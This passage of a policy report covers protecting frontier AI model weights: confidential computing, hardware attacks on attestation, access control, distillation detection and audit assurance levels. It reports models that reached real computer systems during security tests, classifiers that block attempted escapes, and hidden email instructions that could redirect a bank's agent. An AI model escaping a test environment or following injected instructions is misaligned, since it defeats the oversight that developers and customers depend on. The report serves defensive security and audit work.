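The permission also expires unless the server renews it on schedule. If it expires, the server must stop answering and wipe the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique cautioned that a program's change of state can't by itself prove that the key is gone from a production machine's memory.

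OPAQUE says it tested this exchange on one H100 GPU and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. When builds match, an outsider who can rebuild the software from its source can check that the measurement belongs to that source.

The public test suite has 91 checks across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10, from first to fourth). They cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the lineage of models derived from it. All 91 pass, but the suite supplies synthetic evidence with synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so every check could presumably pass on a laptop with no confidential computing hardware. The result shows that the code responds correctly to good and bad evidence, and Siddique calls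 it a self-test rather than independent certification. Testing the hardware requires a separate exercise on the machine the bank will use.

An approved measurement does not mean that the software is safe. If the vendor approves a program with a function for exporting weights, the program can still export them. Someone has to read the code before the vendor approves its measurement.

### How much does it slow a model down?

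Published estimates of how much protection slows a running model range from almost nothing to more than a third of the system's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on H100 GPUs, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. It also tested Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters running entirely on protected CPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 with both standard and modified software.

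| Study | Hardware | Model and setting | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput; first token takes 21.8% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput; first token takes 27.8% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
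| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | About 10–13%; step time up 24% in a lower-precision format |

The throughput losses given here for Wang and colleagues are smaller than the 17.7% and 21.1% in their abstract because they divided the difference by the confidential throughput rather than the normal throughput.

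Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, since the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Each instruction that the processor sends to a B200 GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step of generating text needed about 185 instructions, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the instructions can avoid most of this delay.

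Software can't eliminate the performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and the size of the loss depends on the workload. With eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. A bank whose agent writes two-line replies should therefore expect a larger loss than the headline figure.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low overhead figures, and they assumed the protection worked without testing it. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off, so their machine was not fully secured either. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity and then measuring the real workload. Overhead this low is a weak reason for leaving confidential computing out of a standard for running models, though training is a harder case.

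### Attacks on the hardware

In four attacks published in 2025 and 2026, researchers got past confidential computing by placing a small circuit board between a server's memory and the socket it plugs into. The attacks required a few minutes of physical access, and some also required control of the host's software. Confidential computing is already supposed to withstand an attacker who controls that software, so the significant extra requirement was physical access.

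*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to a common weakness. While the key stays the same, the processor always encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Fixing this requires a hardware change.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes if the operating system is already compromised. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use these keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any protection. A service like WCM's could then send the model's key to an unprotected machine, because it can't distinguish the chip's signature from one made by an attacker with the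 stolen key.

WireTap, an earlier attack on older memory, took 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes WireTap's discoverers, who advise against letting arbitrary machines join a network as trusted members.

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, makes a server's memory silently discard new data. Suppose a protected program changes a payment from "approved" to "blocked". If DDRop discards the change, the processor later reads "approved", which still decrypts correctly. The processor has no assurance that the data is the latest version, a guarantee called memory freshness. A single-use challenge does not restore memory freshness, which is different from the freshness of an attestation report. Asad and Grunseid list replay of old data among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects, but DDRop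 shows that current servers can miss it.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack whose parts cost $159. On Intel TDX, they used it to read a victim's protected memory and to make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that they demonstrated the memory read only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger integrity mode does not prevent the forged attestation. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP, but no simple software patch will fix the underlying problem on either technology.

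Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel (2025) had taken the same position on TEE.fail. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large models, excludes them along with swapped GPUs.

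A chip maker can reasonably decline to promise protection against someone with a circuit board and access to the server. But this exclusion matters a great deal for WCM, which is meant to keep out a customer who owns the building. DDRop is cheap enough for RAND's weakest attacker class, OC1, but because it requires access to the server, a dishonest technician, one of the insiders in OC3, is the more realistic threat.

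Some attacks don't require physical access. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) described a software-only attack, disclosed in April 2026, that lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation. AMD responded with firmware updates. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software alone to extract a root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update can't undo the theft of a secret, so anyone relying on an affected chip has to stop accepting its signatures.

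Another problem is that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found this flaw in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. WCM delivers its key differently, so it may not share the flaw, but its defence against relays should undergo the same formal analysis.

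### Computing without seeing the data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key's owner can read. A bank could encrypt a customer's question, send it to a vendor and decrypt the answer, without trusting the vendor's chips to keep the question secret. This protects the customer's data from the vendor, but the vendor's server usually still holds readable weights, so an intruder on that server could steal the model.

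Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several computers so that none of them sees the whole. For example, to hide the number 7, a bank could give three servers the shares 52, 31 and 24. These add up to 107, and the bank keeps only the last two digits of any total, which here are 07. The servers can multiply the hidden number by 3 without learning what it is. Each multiplies its own share, giving 156, 93 and 72. These add up to 321, and the last two digits are 21, the correct answer.

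Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because the servers have to exchange messages. Running a language model takes billions of these multiplications if the weights are hidden too, and it also uses functions more complicated than multiplication. Secrecy depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so three servers run by one company would give little protection against that company.

In 2023, PUMA, a system for three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Later systems are faster, but an ordinary GPU needs only milliseconds per token. Companies are still investing in both methods. According to an announcement in ITWeb Africa (2026), OPAQUE acquired technology that uses them for confidential training, but the announcement included no cost figures.

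These methods may suit small models, or a single sensitive calculation such as a credit score. Requiring them for language models in general would be premature, but criteria could allow them as an alternative where a developer shows that they are fast enough.

### What could criteria require now?

For a proprietary model on somebody else's machines, criteria could reasonably require confidential computing, with conditions that address the known failures:

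- **Fresh evidence.** The key service shall demand attestation from the processor and every GPU, in answer to a single-use challenge, before it releases a key. The server shall renew its permission at least once a day, and shall stop and erase the key if it can't.
- **Revocation.** The key service shall refuse chips with known compromised keys and firmware below a stated version. The custodian shall be able to cut off a machine within an hour of learning of a compromise, and shall rehearse this.
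- **Known machines in a guarded site.** The key service shall accept only listed machines. Two people shall be present whenever anyone opens a server, and staff shall inspect its memory sockets on delivery and after maintenance.
- **Reviewed software.** Someone independent of the software's authors shall check it for ways to export weights, keys or prompts before anyone approves its measurement.

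The time limits are illustrative, but without some limit an auditor couldn't fail a company that took a month to revoke a stolen key. A one-hour limit does little if the server keeps its key until the next daily renewal, so the custodian needs a way to stop the server before then.

The list of machines has some technical support. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines use in attestation, and that anyone relying on a machine should understand its physical protection. As *TEE Anchor* argues, a closely guarded data centre resists these attacks better, but attestation can't show whether someone has opened the server.

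Guarding a site doesn't prevent every attack on the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues include supply-chain tampering and access compelled by law among the ways an attacker could reach it. Inspection can help with tampering, but site security can't prevent access ordered by a court. An international standard should therefore require the developer to name the country where each protected machine is located and the company that controls the building. If either is among the attackers the weights need protection from, the developer should run the model somewhere else.

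## Who and what should be able to reach the model?

Even a developer that guards its building and encrypts its disks must let some people and programs use the model. Researchers run experiments on it, internal services load its weights, customers send it questions, and AI agents do a growing share of the work around it. Few of them need the weights file itself, and RAND pointed out in 2024 that most uses of the weights do not require full read access. The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts.

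### Staff

A researcher can compare two versions of a model by sending prompts to both and reading the answers, without downloading either one. A technician who replaces broken disks has to enter the machine room but does not need permission to decrypt anything. RAND therefore recommends tying access to a person's role.

The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning dishonest in a given year. If 400 employees can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. With 20 employees, it is about 2%. If copying requires two of those 20 to act together, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.02%.

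That last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that people turn dishonest independently and that an honest approver always spots a bad request. A thief may recruit a colleague or tell a busy one a plausible story. Approval by a second person works better when the request states which file is involved, where it is going, why, and for how long. The requester should not be able to pick a subordinate as the approver. Administrators should also need a second person's approval to switch the rule off.

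Standing access is permission that stays in force even when no one is using it. With time-limited access, an engineer repairing a server that holds model weights might get two hours, after which the permission expires automatically. An intruder who steals the engineer's account the following week gets much less than they would with standing access.

Login is a common weak point. An employee can type a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, and the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or a hardware security key, which signs a challenge tied to the site's address, so a response captured by a fake page won't work on the real one. Malware on a laptop can still take over a session after a genuine login, which is another reason to make permissions expire quickly.

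Background checks may reveal a history of fraud, but a gang or a foreign state can still bribe or threaten someone who passed them. Developers therefore have to review access when people change roles, remove it on the day they leave, and look into odd behaviour, such as a researcher opening files from a project they have never worked on.

### Internal software

Each program needs a service identity, which is a credential of its own. The credential should ideally expire within hours. A training job should not use an engineer's login or share a password with other programs, because nobody could tell which program had made a request, or cut one off without stopping the rest. When two services connect, each should check the other's credential instead of trusting every machine on the same network.

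Developers also separate the environments where they experiment, train models and serve customers, so that an intruder on a test server still has to find a way into production. Shared tools can undo this separation. If one tool installs software in every environment, anyone who controls that tool also controls the environments. An auditor should look for such tools, because a network diagram may show the environments as separate even when a tool connects them.

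In production, only a small, reviewed set of programs should be able to read the weights. These programs could answer prompts or run approved experiments but would have no function for copying the weights, an arrangement RAND calls a copy-resistant interface. Someone other than the author has to review every change to the programs, since a few added lines of code could let them export the weights. The interface must also limit what it returns. If it lets a researcher inspect any 1,000 parameters at a time, a script making 1,000 requests a second could rebuild a trillion-parameter model in under 12 days.

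### How long would it take to copy the weights?

A limit on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, slows the theft of a model, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second could send it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, sending it would take 100 days.

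The estimate depends on what the thief takes and by how many routes:

| What leaves | Amount of data | Time at 10 gigabytes a day per route |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| All parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| All parameters, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 50 days |
| The compressed copy, by five routes with separate caps | 500 gigabytes | 10 days |
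| Only the developer's changes to a public model | 20 gigabytes, for example | 2 days |

Compressing a model to half a byte per weight usually reduces its quality, but a thief may accept that. Stealing part of a model is most useful when the rest is already public. The cap on outbound data should apply to all routes combined, though it won't stop someone from leaving with a copy on a drive. Slowing a theft also helps only if somebody notices before it finishes, and a developer that reviews its logs once a quarter might notice too late.

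Such a low cap is impractical on the connection to customers. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens, and a popular service could send more than that in a day. The cap has to apply to data leaving the weight store instead. The servers that answer customers also hold copies of the weights, and an intruder there could hide pieces of them in replies to an accomplice. To detect this, the developer could compare the number of bytes those servers send with the number of tokens the model generates.

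### Customers who copy the model

Customers can use model extraction, which AI companies usually call distillation, to copy much of what a model has learned. The companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One proxy network, a service that resells access, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.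 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation, that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Outsiders can't check most of this, and some of the dates don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese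 embassy had called similar White House claims "pure slander".

A rate limit restricts how many requests one account can send, but it does little against a campaign with thousands of accounts. At 1,000 requests a day each, 1,000 accounts can still send a million a day. Identity checks make each extra account harder to get. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

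Monitoring looks for the overall pattern of a campaign to extract a model's capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately. A legitimate company running a large job overnight could show both signs, so they justify a closer look but not a ban.

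### How well does detection work?

In a laboratory test, attempts to copy a model by querying it were easy to detect unless the copying queries were a small share of the total. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that converts each query into numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far a batch of 1,500 queries differs from ordinary ones. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch made up entirely of copying queries. It caught 93.7% of batches when copying queries made up a tenth of the batch, and 59% when they made up a twentieth.

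Extraction campaigns are harder to detect in real traffic. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried the same kind of test on a log of real conversations. The test caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems, with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues drew their reference queries and their ordinary test queries from the same collections, while real users' interests change from week to week, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems.

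Khilar built a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught simple copying campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the copying accounts also sent ordinary questions to disguise themselves, it still caught them in 50–96% of weeks. But copying accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported would be only 2.4% of the accounts on a service with a million active accounts.

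Detectors also flag some honest work as copying. Groups that ran a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one of Khilar's detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. Even so, monitoring made copying less effective. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

Once a provider has identified some of a campaign's accounts, the timing of requests can help it find others. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next question. The number of requests in progress never exceeds eight and barely changes, whereas the number from 40 independent users would rise and fall. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and used timing patterns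 to rank all the others. For several common ways of sharing out requests, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92–100% of the time after 20 minutes. A company that spreads legitimate work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so timing shows that accounts share software but not why. A campaign can avoid detection by tying each copy of its program to one account, although this cut its throughput to 55–61% when quotas were tight and it could run few requests at once.

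Providers report better results from protecting the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before answering, which is especially useful for training a copy. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by about 90–99%. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those averages held in practice, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 540,000. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

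Copying has not necessarily fallen in line with these figures, because a distiller can still train on final answers and a provider can hardly measure what an unnoticed campaign has taken. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as under 0.1%. An auditor would have to know whether that means requests or accounts, because 0.1% of ten million honest accounts is 10,000 customers wrongly flagged.

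Help Net Security reports that the US agencies suggest giving suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. A bank wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and not know why. Criteria that allow this should require the provider to record each case and give customers a way to challenge it.

### AI agents

An agent may act as a customer, an internal program or something close to a member of staff. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. The company concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of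 the environment.

Anthropic now asks evaluators who test models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment by default, keep the API keys outside it and check the seal before every evaluation. The instructions to the model have to state what it may do. They should tell it not to use the internet, rather than say that there is no internet, because a false statement may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. In its own tests, Anthropic runs a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. It blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

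The bank's agent needs its own credential, so that the bank can tell the agent's actions from an employee's in the logs and cut it off without locking anyone else out. Its permission could cover only the customer whose email it is handling and expire when the case closes, so that a hidden instruction in one email could not change another customer's payments. A separate service should hold the password and make the calls, so that the agent never sees the password and can't reveal it.

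Some actions should require a person's approval. The agent might correct a misspelled reference by itself, but an employee would have to approve a new account number on a payment. That employee should see the old and new numbers directly from the payment system, because the agent's summary could repeat false information from the attacker. The bank also has to keep the number of requests manageable, since someone who reviews 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

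The log should record the agent's instructions, each action, who approved it and the result, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Revoking the agent's access means cancelling its credential, closing any open sessions, stopping any queued payments and shutting down any other agents it started, which may have credentials of their own. The bank should rehearse these steps and know how to finish or reverse a correction that the agent left half completed.

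### What developers say about their own access controls

Anthropic says it began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. As part of this effort, the company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services.

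These are sensible measures, but Anthropic published no counts. Readers can't tell whether the number of accounts with standing access fell from, say, 1,000 to 900 or from 100 to five, or how many exceptions to the traffic block remain. Anthropic planned to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of that summer's incidents. Those incidents happened in outside test environments, so the review would not necessarily examine which employees can read the weights.

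Outsiders can check more of the controls on customers than of those on staff. A researcher with an ordinary account can test a rate limit or see whether the model reveals its reasoning. A company's detailed description of an attack can also make the limits of internal controls clearer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking encryption or reaching stored chats, so tighter limits on staff access would not have stopped them.

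### Does tight access slow research?

Tightening security quickly can disrupt other work. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to safeguards and security work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. This shows the disruption from catching up quickly, but not how much the new rules slow everyday research. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic through its controls on customers.

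Developers can reduce the burden of access controls by matching them to the risk. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that recommends controls based on a developer's answers about its system, so a team with a small, low-risk model need not adopt the rules for a frontier model. Copy-resistant interfaces also help, because they let researchers work with a model without requesting access to the weights file. If 200 researchers each lost ten minutes a day to access requests, the company would lose about 33 hours of work daily. An interface that freed 180 of them from making requests would reduce the loss to about three hours.

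Criteria could also require developers to measure how long staff wait for access to be approved and to keep an approver on call. Slow approval is a security problem because a researcher who has waited a day for a file has a good reason to keep a private copy.

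## What would an auditor examine, and what counts as evidence?

The value of an audit depends on where the auditor looks and what they accept as proof. For example, a researcher's private copy of the weights won't appear in the developer's access records. An auditor who reads only those records could report that access is well controlled, even if the copy is on an unguarded machine.

Auditors have no agreed procedure for AI systems, but the usual steps of an audit carry over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how these steps could work for frontier developers. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would probably gain work if companies followed the proposal.

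### Scope, criteria and access

An audit's scope sets out which systems, sites and assets the auditor will examine. A developer may have strong login checks and rate limits on its public API but protect its stored model weights poorly. Even an accurate audit of the API alone would then be misleading about the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company by one part of it. An auditor makes the same error by examining the flagship model and missing an internal research version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit.

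A company can also narrow the scope by leaving out an asset. India's CERT-In issued general rules for cybersecurity audits in July 2025. They require an auditor who doesn't receive an in-scope asset to record this in the report, give the reason and tell CERT-In (Aryan, 2025, *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies*).

The auditor and the company then agree on the criteria. For frontier AI, they may have to combine laws, standards and the company's own policies. They should write down the tests, measurements and pass marks before anyone sees a result, which scientists call pre-registration. The acceptance criteria in the draft European standard prEN 18282 would also need to be pre-registered.

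An access agreement specifies what the auditor may see, how the auditor must store it and who settles disputes. It should also cover refusals. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. A developer that refused to list who can change its key permissions would get a worse result, so it would gain nothing by hiding an unfavorable list.

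### Gathering the evidence

An auditor would review documents first, because this takes little effort and shows what is supposed to happen. These might include the security policy, the inventory of weight copies, network diagrams and reports of past incidents. Interviews then show how people actually work. For example, an auditor could ask a night-shift engineer how she restarts a model when the key service is down. If she mentions an emergency account, the auditor has found a means of access to the weights, and the policy may not cover it.

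In a configuration check, the auditor compares the settings of real machines with the documents. The auditor should export the settings personally or watch someone do it, since an employee could edit the file before handing it over. The auditor also has to confirm that the system being examined is the one customers use, because a developer might otherwise present a carefully configured test server.

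Auditors often check a sample because they can't check everything. Sampling usually finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If one of 200 stored copies of the weights is unencrypted, a random sample of 20 has only a 10% chance of including it, and a thief needs only that one copy. An auditor should therefore use software to check the encryption settings of all 200, and save sampling for work that needs human judgement, such as reading the reasons given in access requests.

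The auditor would next carry out technical testing. CERT-In's 2025 rules discourage testing by automated tools alone, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*. A scanner may report an old password and an overly broad permission as two minor weaknesses, without showing that an attacker could use them together to reach the model's weights. A human tester can try the combination.

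The company shouldn't see the tests in advance. If the vendor of the bank's model obtained the malicious emails that testers planned to send, it could train the model to reject those emails and leave it vulnerable to other malicious emails. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

Testing should also cover whether anyone notices an attack. The Quint argued that audits in India must test detection first, because the six-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the organisation notices it. A tester could make the bank's agent read a record outside its permissions, then time how long the bank takes to respond.

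### From findings to follow-up

A finding is useful when the auditor states the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. The company can do little with "Key management needs improvement", but if the auditor writes "One administrator can approve her own request to export the master key", the company knows what to fix and another auditor can check the fix.

Brundage and colleagues would then let the company respond to the draft by correcting factual errors, supplying evidence the auditor missed and objecting to conclusions. The auditor would record the objections and how they were handled. They also expect companies to fix some problems before the report comes out. That improves security, but the report should still record those problems, because readers will judge a company differently if they know that the auditor found six routes to the weights, which the company then closed,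 than if they see only a clean result.

The opinion states the auditor's overall conclusion, along with the scope, the level of confidence, the reasoning and any exclusions. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full report. The public may get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. In the follow-up, the auditor repeats the tests that failed, because a closed ticket in the company's records doesn't prove that the problem was fixed.

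### Exists, operates, withstands attack

Evidence can show that a control exists, that it operated over a period, or that it withstands attack. For a rule that two people must approve every export of an encryption key, a screenshot of the setting is evidence that the control exists, and a year of approval records is evidence that it operated during that year. If a skilled tester tries to export the key without a second person's approval and fails, that is evidence that the control withstands attack, at least by that tester.

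Companies tend to offer evidence that a control exists, because it is the easiest kind to produce. But the control may have been switched on the day before the auditor arrived. Records of its operation rule that out, but they don't show whether the control would stop a violation if nobody attempted one during the period they cover. A successful test shows that the control can stop a violation, but it doesn't replace the records, because the company could have suspended the control for months before the test.

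Suppose a developer claims, "The weights are encrypted and no one person can decrypt them." Different evidence would support different parts of that claim:

| Evidence | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Someone at the company made the claim on a certain date | Whether the claim is true |
| Configuration export | The listed systems required encryption and two approvals at that moment | Earlier settings, and copies stored elsewhere |
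| Key-use log | How the key service handled each request during the period | Missing entries, and decryption outside the service |
| Live attempt | One person failed to decrypt a file by the routes tried that day | Other routes and stronger attackers |
| Continuous monitoring | No monitored setting or request broke the rule while the monitor was working | Anything the monitor doesn't cover |

Even a questionnaire has some value, because a false written answer can have consequences if a contract refers to it. An auditor can use the answers to decide what to check, but they don't prove anything about the encryption.

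Most entries in the log will probably be automatic requests from the servers that run the model, which no person approves. An engineer who can change the code on one of those servers might be able to copy the weights without a second person's approval. The claim would then be false as most readers would understand it, even if two people approved every key export. The auditor therefore needs to know who can change the server's code as well as who can use the key.

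For the live attempt, the developer can encrypt a dummy file under the same rules as the weights. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account tries to decrypt it alone. If that fails, the tester tries to switch off the two-person rule, add a machine to the permitted list, restore an old backup, or persuade a busy colleague to approve the request without reading it. The claim is false if any attempt succeeds, and more believable, though not proven, if they all fail.

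To support this claim for a whole year, an auditor would need at least the configuration of every known copy, a complete log of key use, and a serious attempt by testers to attack the live system. The auditor should also report how strong an attacker the testers imitated.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit gives. The levels differ mainly in how long the auditor spends, how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of its internals, and white-box access gives a full view:

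| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box, with some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with extensive documents and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
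| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Very little; unknown methods of evasion remain possible | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are described as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception by a company with plenty of resources, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

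An AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how secure the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's security is terrible. RAND's Security Levels describe the strength of the protection, so a developer reporting its security to a customer would need to give both, for example "SL3, confirmed at AAL-2".

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. That last group could, for example, include any company that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

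AAL-1 is a low minimum for the security of weights. The auditor tests one system, mainly through its API, and relies on written statements for much of the rest. Someone sending prompts to a model can't tell whether its backup files are encrypted. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and can detect basic security control failures, but only in the areas examined. Criteria that accept an AAL-1 audit should add a separate check of how the company stores its weights and keys.

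In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon, but were uncertain about both dates. The main obstacle is establishing that the evidence is complete. An auditor can examine every record the company provides and still not know about a training run the company left out, or about weights that someone copied to a USB stick and took away.

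One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its chips. If a developer's chips could have run for 100 million hours in total and it can account for only 80 million, the auditor should ask how the other 20 million were used. AAL-4 would also use hardware attestation, which researchers have already forged by physically attacking servers. The proposal includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, but that wouldn't reveal a circuit board removed before the inspection.

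### CERT-In's audit rules

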